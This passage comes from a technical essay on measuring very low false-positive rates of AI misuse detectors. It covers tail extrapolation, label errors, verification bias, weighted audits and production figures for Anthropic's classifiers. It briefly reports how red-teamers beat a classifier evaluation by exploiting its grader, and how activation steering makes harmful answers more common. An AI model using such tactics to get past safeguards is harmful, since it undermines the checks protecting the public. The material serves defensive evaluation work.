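The developer first picks a high score u that a few hundred of the negatives exceed. The next step is to fit a curve, the *generalized Pareto distribution*, to the amounts by which they exceed it. The estimated probability that a negative's score S exceeds u by more than y is then

P(S > u + y) = ζ(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here ζ is the share of negatives that score above u, which the developer counts. The scale σ is a positive number in the same units as the score, and a larger σ means a longer tail. The shape ξ determines how the probability falls at high scores. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes ζe^(−y/σ), and each equal increase in score cuts the probability by the same factor. If ξ is positive, the decline slows as scores rise, so very high scores are more common. If ξ is below zero, no negative can score above u − σ/ξ.

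The shape parameter ξ has little effect near u but a large effect far above it. Of the scores that exceed u, 0.7% also exceed u + 5σ if ξ is zero, 3.1% if it is 0.2, and none if it is −0.2.

To find the threshold for a target rate p, the developer solves the formula for y:

y = (σ/ξ) × [(ζ/p)^ξ − 1], or σ × ln(ζ/p) when ξ is zero

*Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) compares the theorem behind this curve to the central limit theorem. The tails of many distributions approach a generalized Pareto curve as u rises, much as averages of many kinds of data approach a bell curve. The theorem doesn't specify how high u has to be for a particular detector. The review also notes that only the scores above u contribute to the extrapolation, so the effective sample is a few hundred of the 10,000 scores.

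*Extreme Binary Classification* (2026) uses the same theory for the opposite goal of finding classifiers that miss almost no positives, and derives conditions under which this problem has a solution.

### Ten thousand negatives and a target of 0.001%

Suppose that the developer has 10,000 independent negatives and fits the top 200, so ζ is 2%. The fit gives a shape of zero. For a target of 0.001%, the threshold belongs at

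y = σ × ln(0.02/0.00001) = 7.6σ

above u. The highest of the 200 scores would typically lie between 5σ and 6σ above u, so the threshold is in a region where the developer has no data.

The standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of fitted scores. With 200 scores it is 0.07, so the true shape could easily be 0.14, two standard errors higher. In that case the true false-positive rate is

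0.02 × (1 + 0.14 × 7.6)^(−1/0.14) = 0.011%

This is about eleven times the target, so the service would have 1,130 false alarms a day instead of 100. The calculation assumes the fitted σ is correct, but a fit that underestimates ξ tends to overestimate σ, which raises the threshold and reduces the factor to about seven. If the true shape is −0.14, no harmless score can reach the threshold, and the developer has given up sensitivity without any benefit.

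The next table repeats the calculation for four targets. The last column gives the upper end of the exact 95% interval, which is what the developer could conclude by counting alone if the test produced the expected number of false alarms (rounded to a whole number).

| Target rate | Negatives expected above the threshold | True rate if ξ is 0.14 | Upper end from counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 5 | 0.10% | 0.12% |
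| 0.01% | 1 | 0.038% | 0.056% |
| 0.001% | 0.1 | 0.011% | 0.037% |
| 0.0001% | 0.01 | 0.004% | 0.037% |

At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, fitting a curve is barely better than counting. At 0.0001%, the fit gives a limit nine times lower than counting does, but that limit depends entirely on the curve keeping its shape. More data improves the estimate only slowly. Even with 40,000 negatives and 800 fitted scores, an error of two standard errors in ξ would still multiply a rate of 0.001% by 4.5.

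### The biometric standard

*Accuracy Limits as a Barrier to Biometric System Security* (2024) reports that systems in NIST's tests have reached false match rates as low as 10^(−9.6), about one in 4 billion. Under the rule of 3, testers would need 12 billion independent comparisons to support such a rate, which gives them a strong reason to extrapolate.

*Modeling Biometric Systems Using the General Pareto Distribution* (2008) fitted generalized Pareto curves to the tails of biometric scores. The push to standardize the method came from Japan, where Yamada and Himaga cited the cost of collecting biometric data as the motive in *International Standardization of New Authentication Accuracy Evaluation Method Using Two Statistical Models* (2021). The result was ISO/IEC 5152, *Biometric performance estimation methodologies using statistical models* (2024).

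The standard covers false match rates in one-to-one comparisons. It doesn't cover database searches, transactions that allow several attempts, or certification. One of its two methods is the generalized Pareto fit. The other divides the scores into blocks and fits a related curve, the generalized extreme value distribution, to the highest few scores from each block (typically one to five).

For the Pareto fit, the tester plots the estimated ξ against a range of starting points u. If the curve fits the scores above one starting point, it also fits those above every higher one with the same ξ, so the plot should have a flat stretch. The tester picks u near the lower end of that stretch to keep as many scores as possible. The tester then checks the fit with a quantile-quantile plot, which compares each observed score with the score that the fitted curve predicts for the same rank. If the points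 stray from the diagonal, the tester picks another u.

ISO requires testers to report a confidence interval and its confidence level with the extrapolated rate, and to describe any groups of people they analyse separately. But it lets testers choose which threshold to report, and suggests treating the estimate with the narrowest interval as the most reliable. A tester who tries several starting points and thresholds and reports the best-looking result has the same problem as a developer who tries 20 detectors, and the reported interval doesn't account for that selection.

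### Comparisons with direct counting

The method's developers have tested it on real scores. *Evaluation on Biometric Accuracy Estimation Using Generalized Pareto (GP) Distribution* (Yamada and Matsunami, 2021) applied it to face, gait and voice comparisons and reported a gain of about 5 to 10 times. *Evaluation of Biometric Accuracy with Small Samples Using Extreme Value Distribution* (Matsunami and Yamada, 2022) found that an extreme value estimate from a tenth of the scores was almost as accurate as the rule of 3.

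Japan's economy ministry, METI, gives the saving in samples instead. According to its *New International Standard for Methodologies for Evaluating the Accuracy of Biometric Verification* (2024), the older standard needs 2,450 samples for a false match rate of one in a million and 7,746 for one in 10 million, while the new standard needs only 2,450 for the lower rate. These numbers fit the rule of 3 if each sample is a person and the tester compares everyone with everyone else, which gives about 3 million and 30 million pairs. Testing a third as many people gives a tenth as many pairs, so METI's figure agrees with Matsunami and Yamada's. Both the old and new requirements are too low, because they treat pairs that share a person as independent.

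Estimates can be checked against counts only at rates that the full collection is large enough to show, so the lower rates, for which people most want the method, remain untested. Simulations can test lower rates because the researcher knows the true tail. Hunter (2016), in *Modeling the upper tail of the distribution of facial recognition non-match scores*, simulated scores and compared a Pareto-based model with quantile regression, which estimates a cut-off without assuming a shape for the tail. The two did about equally well at high cut-offs, and the Pareto model did better at extremely high ones. However, simulated scores contain only the irregularities that the researcher thought to include.

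Forensic science has seen a dispute over a similar step in FRStat, a program that assigns error rates to fingerprint comparisons by modelling the tails of two sets of scores. *Defence Against the Modern Arts* (2019) questions whether a curve fitted to 2,000 scores from different people's prints can represent how often such prints really score high. Counting alone could not support a rate below 0.15% with that many scores. An error in the estimated rate could help convict an innocent person.

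### A group missing from the sample

Confidence intervals for ξ assume that the sample contains the same mixture of cases as real use, and the more serious failure occurs when it doesn't. For example, identical twins produce far higher face recognition scores than other pairs of people. A test on unrelated volunteers could therefore have a smooth tail, a stable ξ and a straight quantile-quantile plot, and still give a false match rate that is much too low for a population that includes twins.

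According to the ISO standard, relatives can create a small second peak among the highest scores. ISO holds that extrapolation still works for such data, and recommends analysing groups separately if they clearly differ and are too large to ignore. That advice helps only when the sample includes enough relatives to form a peak. Hunter found that gender, glasses and age difference also strongly affect the tail, so twins are only an extreme case of a broader effect.

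In AI traffic, the counterpart might be a firm that uses a language model to moderate a website. The firm quotes other people's requests for weapons or malware in its prompts and asks the model to label them. The task is harmless, but the text is nearly identical to that of actual misuse. Other candidates are a company that automatically summarizes chemical safety sheets and a customer who arrives after the test.

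Suppose such a group sends 1 in 20,000 harmless exchanges and the detector flags half of them. This adds 0.0025 percentage points to the false-positive rate, or 250 false alarms a day. A random sample of 10,000 negatives has a 61% chance of containing no exchange from the group. In that case, the fit predicts 100 false alarms a day but the service gets about 350, even if the curve is perfectly accurate for all other exchanges. If the sample contains one of the group's exchanges, it appears as a single outlier, which a developer could easily dismiss.

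This is consistent with the theorem. The tail of the full mixture may well approach a Pareto curve, but only at scores high enough that the unusual group dominates, and the sample has no data there.

### Scores that tie or saturate

The fit also requires scores that vary smoothly, and many misuse detectors don't produce them. The fine-tuned judge for StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, returns only 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. If 30 of 10,000 harmless texts score 1, no threshold gives a measured rate between zero and 0.3%. A fitted curve might put the threshold for 0.001% at 1.2, but the judge never scores any text above 1, so the detector would miss every harmful text.

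When a detector returns a probability, its highest scores crowd together just below 1, and rounding turns many of them into ties. A developer can spread them out with the logit, ln(s/(1 − s)), where s is the score. This places 0.999 at 6.9 and 0.99999 at 11.5. The developer has to transform the unrounded scores, because a score stored as 1.000 has lost the information needed for the fit. The logit also changes the shape of the tail, so the developer has to repeat the diagnostics on the new scale and shouldn't choose a scale because it gives the lowest false-positive rate.

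### Forecasts of rare model behaviour

The most direct test of these ideas on language models concerns harmful answers rather than false alarms. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict from a few hundred requests how a model would respond to the worst of many thousands. They scored each request by its *elicitation probability* p, the chance that a random answer to it shows the harmful behaviour. Even a request that the model nearly always refuses has such a probability, so the researchers have a continuous score to work with before any harmful answer has appeared.

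They transformed the score to ψ = −ln(−ln p), took the ten highest values, and fitted a straight line between ψ and the logarithm of the share of requests that exceed it. Extending the line gives the forecast for a larger number of requests. This is equivalent to fitting a generalized Pareto tail with ξ fixed at zero. Fixing ξ makes the fit possible with only ten points, but leaves no allowance for a different tail shape. Even if ξ is zero, an estimate of σ from ten points has a standard error of about 32% (1/√10). Over a thousandfold extrapolation, an error of that size changes the estimated share by a factor of about nine.

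The main test used 100,000 generated requests for instructions on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When the researchers used only 900 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Over all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were that close, and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a bell curve fitted to all the scores were worse, with an average error of 2.4 powers of ten, and were too low 72% of the time.

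The share of requests whose elicitation probability exceeds a fixed limit is a closer counterpart of a false-positive rate. Jones and colleagues forecast this share when it was too small to appear in the sample, and their forecasts were off by a factor of six to seven on average. Forecasts from the bell curve were off by a factor of 2,000 or more. The difference is good evidence for fitting the tail separately. Still, a forecast of 100 false alarms a day, if it were as accurate as theirs, would be compatible with an actual count of 600.

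Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence or keyword, which a computer can calculate without generating answers. A smaller experiment with sampled answers had an average error of only 0.17 powers of ten, or a factor of about 1.5. In every case, the evaluation requests and later requests came from the same source, and the extrapolation covered at most a factor of 1,000. The researchers leave uncertainty estimates and changes in the requests to future work.

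Later work has improved the scores that go into such forecasts. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of a harmful answer by *importance sampling*. They alter the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model, and weight each harmful answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. With 500 samples, they can estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 answers sampled from the original model would include no harmful ones 95% of the time.

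Angell and colleagues also found that a harmless-looking rewording can greatly change the estimated probability. With the model Phi-4, the estimate was 5 in a trillion for one request and 1.5 in a thousand for a paraphrase of it. They then used estimates for 30% of their 7,725 paraphrased requests to accurately predict the worst cases among the other 70%. But the second group was only about 2.3 times as large as the first, and the random split put paraphrases of the same requests in both groups. The test therefore provides little evidence about how well the method extrapolates to new kinds of request.

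Importance sampling is hard to use for estimating false-alarm rates because the weights depend on the probability that a user will type a particular harmless prompt, which nobody knows. The weights are easy to calculate for a language model's answers because the model assigns a known probability to each one.

Nazeri and colleagues object that such forecasts are empirical estimates with no guarantee. Their method searches the tree of possible answers to one prompt and adds up the exact probabilities of the harmful answers it finds. Even if the search misses many harmful answers, the total never exceeds the true probability of a harmful answer. This guarantee also depends on knowing the answers' probabilities, and it covers only a lower bound.

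### Extrapolating or abstaining

Gao explicitly avoids extrapolating the tail and reports no operating point when the negatives can't support one. A position paper on monitoring, *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026), uses the Pareto formula but calls the resulting threshold "a fitted operating point, not a certified false-alarm guarantee". The paper would count it against a fit if the error rate on new data fell outside the stated uncertainty, or if the estimates changed with the choice of u.

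Supporters of extrapolation can reply that declining to extrapolate ignores useful information. Suppose two detectors each flag none of 10,000 harmless examples, but the highest score is just below the threshold for one and far below it for the other. The second probably has the lower false-positive rate, yet counting false positives gives both the same upper bound. Jones and colleagues add that nobody can test a model on billions of requests before release, and that on a logarithmic scale the step from thousands to billions is only somewhat longer than the steps they tested. A company also has to set some threshold at launch, and an estimate that may be off by a factor of ten is more useful for that than no estimate.

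The argument against extrapolating is that the assumption of a smooth tail fails without warning. The diagnostics check the curve only where there are data, so a fit that missed the group of moderators in the example would pass them all. A count also depends on a representative sample, but not on the shape of the tail. The bound of 0.03% from 10,000 negatives with no false alarms holds even if the tail isn't smooth, and it would have covered the moderators' false alarms.

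Extrapolating from a small sample also gives only a modest improvement over counting. Suppose a developer uses Kramár and colleagues' 812 long harmless prompts, fits the top 40 scores, estimates the shape ξ as zero and aims for a false-positive rate of 0.05%. If ξ is really two standard errors higher, the true rate is 0.29%. Counting with no false alarms gives a confidence interval with an upper end of 0.45%. The developer would be accepting an untestable assumption for an improvement of about a third.

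For these reasons, an extrapolated rate seems suitable for choosing a provisional threshold or planning the size of the next test, but not for supporting a claim. A paper that reports an extrapolated rate should also report its interval, the choice of u, the number of scores fitted, and the bound calculated from observed counts.

A large service can also check the estimate soon after launch by running the detector for a day without acting on its flags. In the running example, this would produce about 100 false alarms if the fit is right and 1,130 if ξ is 0.14. Real misuse adds at most 100 flags a day, so the developer can distinguish the two cases by the total number of flags. An outside evaluator with a few hundred examples cannot make this check, and neither can a company that wants a separate rate for a rare kind of request.

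## Whether the harmless examples are really harmless

The calculations so far assume that every negative is harmless. In practice, some are real misuse, because a labeller made a mistake or nobody checked. When the detector correctly flags one of these, the test counts it as a false alarm.

Suppose that a share c of the supposed negatives is misuse, that the detector catches a share s of it, and that the true false-positive rate is f. The measured rate is then

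m = (1 − c)f + cs

If 0.1% of the supposed negatives are misuse and the detector catches 80% of them, the second term adds 0.08 percentage points. A detector with a true rate of 0.05% then appears to have a rate of 0.13%, which in the running example would mean 13,000 false alarms a day instead of 5,000. A larger test doesn't correct this error, because it only narrows the confidence interval around 0.13%. The same mislabelling would hardly matter for a detector with a true rate of 5%, because its measured rate would be 5.08%.

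To keep the added error below a tenth of a 0.05% false-positive rate, at most about 1 in 16,000 supposed negatives can be misuse. Random traffic meets this standard if misuse is as rare as 1 in 100,000, because it then adds only 0.0008 percentage points. That same addition would nearly double a rate of 0.001%. Hard negatives are much less likely to meet the standard, because labellers easily make mistakes on requests that closely resemble misuse.

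A developer who knew c and s could solve the formula for f, but the result depends heavily on c. With a measured rate of 0.13% and a sensitivity of 80%, the true rate is 0.09% if c is 0.05% and 0.01% if c is 0.15%. Few developers know the error rate of their labels precisely enough to tell these two cases apart.

Mislabelled negatives also make good detectors look bad. If 0.1% of the examples labelled harmless are actually misuse, a detector that catches 80% of misuse and has a true false-positive rate of 0.01% will have a measured rate of 0.09%. A detector that catches only 20% of misuse and has a true rate of 0.05% will have a measured rate of 0.07%, so it will appear to raise fewer false alarms. If a developer uses this data to set the threshold for a measured rate of 0.05%, the detector can flag at most half of the hidden misuse, however good it is, so it will catch at most about 50%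 of similar misuse in real traffic.

### One person under two identities

Biometric testers have the same problem when one person appears in a database under two names. The software correctly recognizes the person, but the test counts a false match.

NIST's *Operational Ground-Truth* (2012) describes how the institute looked for such duplicates in fingerprint records. Staff compared all the records with one another and inspected the unexpected results by eye. They began with the easiest cases, including the highest-scoring pairs of supposedly different people, and worked down through the scores. They kept a running log of their decisions and used it to find the score below which further checks were unlikely to change any labels. They passed the difficult cases to fingerprint examiners. One collection had a single duplicate among 50,855 people, while a larger operational one had more than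 3,000 among 1.68 million.

In the presentation's worked example, two undetected duplicates in a million searches triple the apparent false match rate, from one in a million to three in a million. This is correct for a rate per search, but the presentation defines the rate per comparison. A million searches of two million records make two trillion comparisons, so a true rate of one in a million would produce two million false matches, and two more would barely change the rate.

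Comparing everyone with everyone dilutes the label errors. The 1.68 million people form about 1.4 trillion pairs, so 3,000 duplicates mislabel only about two pairs in a billion. In misuse detection, each exchange is a single test and there are only thousands of them, so each mislabelled exchange affects a much larger share of the results.

Searches for one face among many are closer to the AI case. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, ran 331,254 searches for people who were supposedly not in the database. They looked at the photographs in the 1,000 highest-scoring pairs of supposedly different people from each of three algorithms, 1,839 distinct pairs in all. They concluded that reviewers would find it very difficult to distinguish between twins, unrelated look-alikes and one person under two identities.

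They removed only 57 pairs, all with an obvious fault. In 12 of these, the two images were copies of the same photograph, and in six the software had found a face printed on a T-shirt. They didn't change the other labels or adjust the published results. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the lowest the study tabulates, about 331 searches return a supposed stranger. For the three algorithms, nearly all of these were probably among the pairs that nobody could classify. The sampling error is small, with a 99% upper bound of 0.115% on the false-positive rate, but that bound doesn't include the uncertainty about how to label these pairs.

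Checking the misses was easier, because two clearly different faces are easy to tell apart. Grother and colleagues reviewed 600 failed matches and found that about 15% paired photographs of different people. Another 30% or so included a photograph of a tattoo of a face. Because of these errors, the measured miss rate could not fall below about 0.18%. The best algorithm had already reached that rate, so its true miss rate was close to zero.

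In face recognition, a sudden rise in misses at very low false-positive rates is a warning sign of mislabelled pairs, because the threshold has to rise above those pairs' scores and so rejects many genuine matches too. In the presentation *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) still attributes this pattern to label errors, twins and siblings. If a misuse detector's sensitivity drops sharply at a very low false-positive rate, its developer should likewise read the highest-scoring examples labelled harmless before concluding that the detector is at fault.

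### A year of follow-up

Cancer researchers can't biopsy every healthy participant, so they wait to see who is diagnosed, for up to about a year in both the Galleri validation and Ho and colleagues' mammogram study. Any fixed waiting period causes some errors. If it is too short, slow-growing cancers remain in the healthy group, and detecting one counts as a false positive. If it is too long, doctors find cancers that didn't exist at the time of the test, and these count as misses.

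Suppose that 500 of 100,000 people have cancer and that doctors fail to find 50 of these cancers within the year. If the test flagged 25 of those 50 people, these correct results would be counted as false positives, which would raise the measured false-positive rate by 0.025 percentage points. That increase is minor for a blood test with a rate of 0.5%, but it would raise a misuse detector's rate from 0.05% to 0.075%.

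Misuse has no close equivalent of a diagnosis. A company can look at what the same account does over the following weeks, and repeated attempts to get round the safeguards would be evidence of misuse. But if someone asks one dangerous question and then leaves, the company has no later activity to show whether they meant harm or were a curious student.

### Rechecking only the flagged cases

The remedy that takes the least work is to recheck only the supposedly harmless examples that the detector flagged. Suppose that a test set of 60,000 supposedly harmless examples contains 60 cases of misuse, and that the detector flags 48 of these and 30 harmless examples. An accurate reviewer removes the 48, which leaves 30 false alarms among 59,952 examples, or 0.05%. The 12 cases that the detector missed stay in the set, but they barely change the denominator.

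This works for the false-positive rate but not for sensitivity. If the detector caught 80 of 100 known positives and the developer adds the 48 to that set, measured sensitivity rises from 80% to 128/148, or 86%. It rises because the developer has added only misuse that the detector caught, since nobody looked for the 12 cases it missed.

Rechecking only apparent errors can also raise a detector's measured performance but never lower it, because nobody looks for errors among the decisions counted as correct. For example, if a labeller marked a harmless chemistry question as misuse and the detector flagged it, that false positive would still count as a success. *Label-Free Role-Aware Segmentation of Classroom Recordings* (2026), a study of software that detects when a teacher is speaking, avoided this by also sampling recordings on which the software and the reference transcript agreed. About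 two thirds of the apparent errors on teachers' speech turned out not to be the software's. The measured share of detected teacher speech that was correct rose from 86% to 98%.

Reviewers who know that the detector flagged an example may also judge it too leniently or too harshly. Mixing in unflagged examples and hiding the detector's decisions reduces this problem. When comparing several detectors, the developer should recheck every example that any of them flagged, as Grother and colleagues did by merging the pairs from three algorithms. Otherwise, only some detectors benefit from the corrections.

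### Verification bias

In medicine, checking some results more often than others is called *verification bias*. People with a positive test get a biopsy and most people with a negative test don't, so a study that includes only people who had a biopsy overestimates both sensitivity and the false-positive rate.

The running example shows how large the bias can be. Suppose the company reviews all 5,080 of a day's flags and a random 5,080 of the 9,994,920 unflagged exchanges. The reviewers will find the 80 cases of misuse among the flags and almost certainly none among the others. Among the reviewed exchanges alone, sensitivity is 100% and the false-positive rate is 5,000/10,080, or about 50%.

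The Begg–Greenes correction scales each group back to its true size. Let q be the flag rate, v₁ the share of reviewed flags that are misuse, and v₀ the share of reviewed unflagged exchanges that are misuse. Then

sensitivity = qv₁ / [qv₁ + (1 − q)v₀]

false-positive rate = q(1 − v₁) / [q(1 − v₁) + (1 − q)(1 − v₀)]

The correction assumes that, among exchanges with the same detector decision, whether an exchange gets reviewed doesn't depend on whether it is misuse. Random selection satisfies this assumption, but reviewing exchanges because users appealed violates it, since people whose requests were harmless are more likely to appeal.

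In the example, the correction gives the right false-positive rate, 0.05%. This rate would hardly change if the unflagged exchanges contained far more misuse than expected, because v₀ affects only the denominator, which is about 10 million. When misuse is rare, reviewing every flag therefore gives the false-positive rate almost exactly, even if nobody reviews the unflagged exchanges.

Sensitivity remains almost completely unknown. The corrected estimate is still 100%, because v₀ is zero in the sample. But by the rule of 3, finding no misuse in 5,080 unflagged exchanges is consistent with a misuse rate of up to 0.059% among all unflagged exchanges. At that upper limit, the detector would miss 5,900 attempts a day and have a sensitivity of 1.3%. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) reports the same limitation for a system that monitors safety classifiers and orders an audit of 300 labels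 whenever it raises an alarm. Because the system orders audits only after an alarm, nobody can confirm that nothing is wrong when there is no alarm.

### Anthropic's production results

Cunningham and colleagues measured their final system on live traffic to the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. They ran it in shadow mode, in which a detector scores traffic without acting on the result, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. (An appendix instead attributes the production rates to the first week after deployment. The distinction matters because users who get a refusal may rephrase and try again.)

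The 0.05% is a flag rate, not a false-positive rate, because the number of flags that were real misuse wasn't reported. The formula for mislabelled negatives applies here too, with the prevalence of misuse in place of c. The table shows what a flag rate of 0.05% implies if the system catches 80% of misuse.

| Prevalence of misuse | Flagged misuse, as a share of traffic | Implied false-positive rate |
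|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0008% | 0.049% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.008% | 0.042% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 0.04% | 0.010% |
| 1 in 1,600 | 0.05% | 0% |

When misuse is rare, the false-positive rate can't be noticeably higher than the flag rate. The 0.05% flag rate is therefore an upper limit on how often the system would have refused harmless queries, but the true rate could be much lower. The gap can be large in cancer screening, where positives are more common. According to NHS-Galleri's *How accurate was the test?*, 0.91% of participants tested positive, but the false-positive rate was 0.45%.

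A company can estimate the false-positive rate by reviewing a small random sample of its flags. In the running example, a sample of 300 flags would contain about five cases of misuse. The exact 95% interval for the share of real misuse among flags would run from 0.5% to 3.8%, which puts the false-positive rate between 0.049% and 0.051%. Reviewing the sample would take 25 hours at five minutes per flag.

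The 0.38% that Anthropic published for its original system is how much the classifiers increased the share of conversations that ended in refusal, which is different from this flag rate. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measured the increase on a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. The table lists this result with Anthropic's other production figures. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

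| System | Subject | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | CBRN | Claude.ai traffic refused | about 44% |
| 2025 improved version | CBRN | "False-positive rate" on Claude.ai traffic | about 1.74% |
| 2025 improved version | Chemical weapons | Increase in refusals, per conversation | 0.38% |
| 2026 rebuild of the older design | CBRN | Production queries refused | 0.073% |
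| 2026 final system | CBRN | Production queries flagged in shadow mode | 0.05% |

The 0.38% rate leaves out conversations that the model would have refused anyway, and it covers only chemical weapons. Both limits make it lower than a rate comparable to the 0.05%. But it counts whole conversations, which give the classifiers more chances to raise a flag than single queries do. The rate is based on only about 19 extra refusals, so its 95% interval is roughly 0.23% to 0.59%. Chance can't explain the gap between 0.38% and 0.05%, but the ratio of the two rates doesn't measure how much the design improved.

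None of the figures, including the one that Sharma and colleagues call a false-positive rate, comes from traffic that people had checked for real misuse.

### Billions of unlabelled exchanges

A company that handles billions of exchanges can estimate the false-positive rate at its current threshold by reviewing a few hundred flags. Estimating how much misuse it misses takes far more reviews, because almost none of the traffic has labels and the missed cases are scattered among millions of unflagged exchanges. In the running example, 20 of the day's 9,994,920 unflagged exchanges are misuse, so finding 30 such cases by random sampling would take about 15 million reviews.

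A *weighted audit* uses a limited number of reviews better. The company divides traffic into bands by detector score, reviews a larger share of the high-scoring bands, and multiplies each finding by the number of exchanges that it represents. If band j contains Nⱼ exchanges, and reviewers find xⱼ cases of misuse among nⱼ randomly chosen ones, the estimated total is

total misuse = Σ Nⱼ × xⱼ/nⱼ

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that a similar method remains valid even if the scores are poor, because the scores only divide the population into groups. The method is valid because of the random sampling within each group and the weights. Poor scores only make the estimate less precise.

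Suppose the company has time for 6,000 reviews, or 500 hours of work. The table shows one way to divide them. The company doesn't know the values in the third column.

| Score band | Exchanges | Real misuse | Reviews | Misuse expected in the reviews | Exchanges represented by each review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5,080 | 80 | 1,000 | 16 | 5 |
| Just below the threshold | 20,000 | 15 | 4,000 | 3 | 5 |
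| All others | 9,974,920 | 5 | 1,000 | 0.0005 | 9,975 |

A random sample of 6,000 exchanges would contain about three flags and probably no misuse. The weighted audit should find about 19 cases of misuse. It estimates the false-positive rate to within about 1% of its value. It also estimates that the detector misses about 15 attempts that score just below the threshold, but because the audit found only three of these, the 95% interval runs from 3 to 44.

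The audit can't give a useful upper bound on missed misuse in the lowest band. Even if reviewers find no misuse in 1,000 reviews, the upper bound is about 30,000 missed attempts. Showing that there are at most 20 would take 1.5 million reviews with no misuse found. If reviewers found one of the five real cases, the estimated total would rise by nearly 10,000. The company can therefore report sensitivity only for misuse that scores in the top 0.25% of traffic, and has to rely on commissioned attacks for misuse that scores lower.

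A second detector that makes different mistakes can help, because the company can also sample heavily where that detector's score is high. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on jailbreak attempts, the scores of two separate classifiers agreed more closely with each other than a probe's scores did with those of a separate classifier. A probe and a separate classifier are therefore a promising pair for such an audit, though the audit would still miss misuse that both score low.

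*Dear Algo* (2026) describes a weighted audit of an AI judge that rates whether search and recommendation results are relevant. The auditors started from 48,876 records logged over eight days, oversampled the rarer "irrelevant" and borderline ratings, and weighted the results to represent all the records. To calculate the confidence intervals, they resampled whole users rather than single records. The human labels were the weak point, since only 118 of 300 cases had unanimous labels.

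Reviewers of misuse flags will probably disagree often too. A company can show how much this matters by calculating the false-positive rate twice, counting the unclear cases first as misuse and then as harmless. If reviewers of 300 flags find five cases of misuse, 235 harmless ones and 60 they can't decide, the rate in the running example is between 0.040% and 0.050%. The range is fairly narrow because reviewers are unsure only about flagged exchanges. If they were unsure about 20% of the whole test set, a rate of 0.05% would be impossible to measure.

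### AI judges as labellers

Companies can use another language model as a judge to label far more text than people could read. Even a mediocre judge may be accurate enough to measure false alarms among the flags. Suppose a judge wrongly labels 5% of harmless flags as misuse and recognizes 90% of the real cases. It would label 322 of the day's 5,080 flags as misuse, about four times the true number, but the measured false-positive rate would be 0.048%, close to the true rate of 0.050%.

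The 5% has to be the judge's error rate on flagged exchanges, which may be much higher than its rate on ordinary text. A moderator's prompt that quotes a request for a weapon can mislead the judge for the same reason it misled the detector. If the judge labels half of the false alarms harmful, the measured false-positive rate is half the true one. A judge and a detector that share training are more likely to make the same mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe to reproduce a larger classifier's scores, so that classifier would be a poor judge of the probe's mistakes.

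Searching unflagged traffic for missed misuse is much harder. A judge that wrongly labels 0.1% of harmless text as misuse would produce about 10,000 false alarms a day, when the true number of missed attempts is 20. To keep false alarms below 20 a day, it would need a false-positive rate of about two in a million. A company that had a judge this accurate, and could afford to run it on all traffic, would use it as the detector.

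People can check a sample of the judge's labels and correct the totals. *Governance by Evidence* (2025) used AI to label 19,405 publications and had a person check 1,000 of them without seeing the AI's labels. The audit led to a correction factor of 0.415 for one set of counts, so the AI's labels had inflated those counts by a factor of 2.4.

However, one correction factor may not suit every kind of case. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) tested a program that sorts AI security incidents into categories. In the best category, 93% of its labels were correct, compared with 13% in the worst. Similarly, an average correction factor for misuse flags could be about right overall but badly wrong for biology.

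Judges can also mislabel the positives. Sharma and colleagues used a language model to grade whether attackers had obtained harmful answers. They found that attackers mostly exploited the grader instead of defeating the classifiers. Some reworded the questions into harmless ones, while others got very long answers that happened to contain enough of the expected terms. If such answers count as misuse, a detector that correctly doesn't flag them appears to miss attacks.

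Some developers discard the examples on which AI judges disagree. Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes having several models label each doubtful training example repeatedly, then dropping it if the labels are inconsistent about whether it is safe. This is reasonable for training, but in a test set it would remove many of the harmless examples most likely to cause false alarms. Suppose that 1% of harmless traffic is borderline and the detector flags 4% of it, compared with 0.01% of everything else. The overall false-positive rate is about 0.05%, but a test without the borderline examples would measure about 0.01%.

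## Whether the harmless examples resemble real use

Even if every label in a test set is correct, the measured false-positive rate can be far below the one users experience, because the harmless examples are easier to classify than real traffic. For example, a detector of cyberattack requests will rarely flag a recipe, so a test set full of recipes would give it a very low false-positive rate.

Medical researchers call this problem *spectrum bias*, which Ransohoff and Feinstein described in 1978. A diagnostic test looks more accurate when a study compares very healthy people with very sick ones. Suppose a blood test wrongly flags 0.2% of healthy volunteers and 3% of people with chronic inflammation. A study that recruits only healthy volunteers would measure a false-positive rate of 0.2%. In a population where one person in ten has chronic inflammation, the rate is 0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 3% =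 0.48%.

If group g makes up a share w_g of all negatives and has a false-positive rate of f_g, the overall rate is

f = Σ w_g × f_g

The mix of negative cases depends on who uses the test, so the same test can have different false-positive rates in different populations. A larger sample doesn't correct the error from using the wrong mix, just as it doesn't correct the error from mislabelled examples. Sensitivity likewise depends on the mix of positive cases.

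### Galleri in three studies

The Galleri blood test shows how much this matters, because its makers tested it first on known patients and later on the public. The validation study described earlier, part of the Circulating Cell-free Genome Atlas (CCGA) programme, was a case–control study, so the researchers knew who had cancer when they ran the test. The review *Circulating Tumor DNA in Ovarian Cancer* gives the test's sensitivity in that study as 51.5%.

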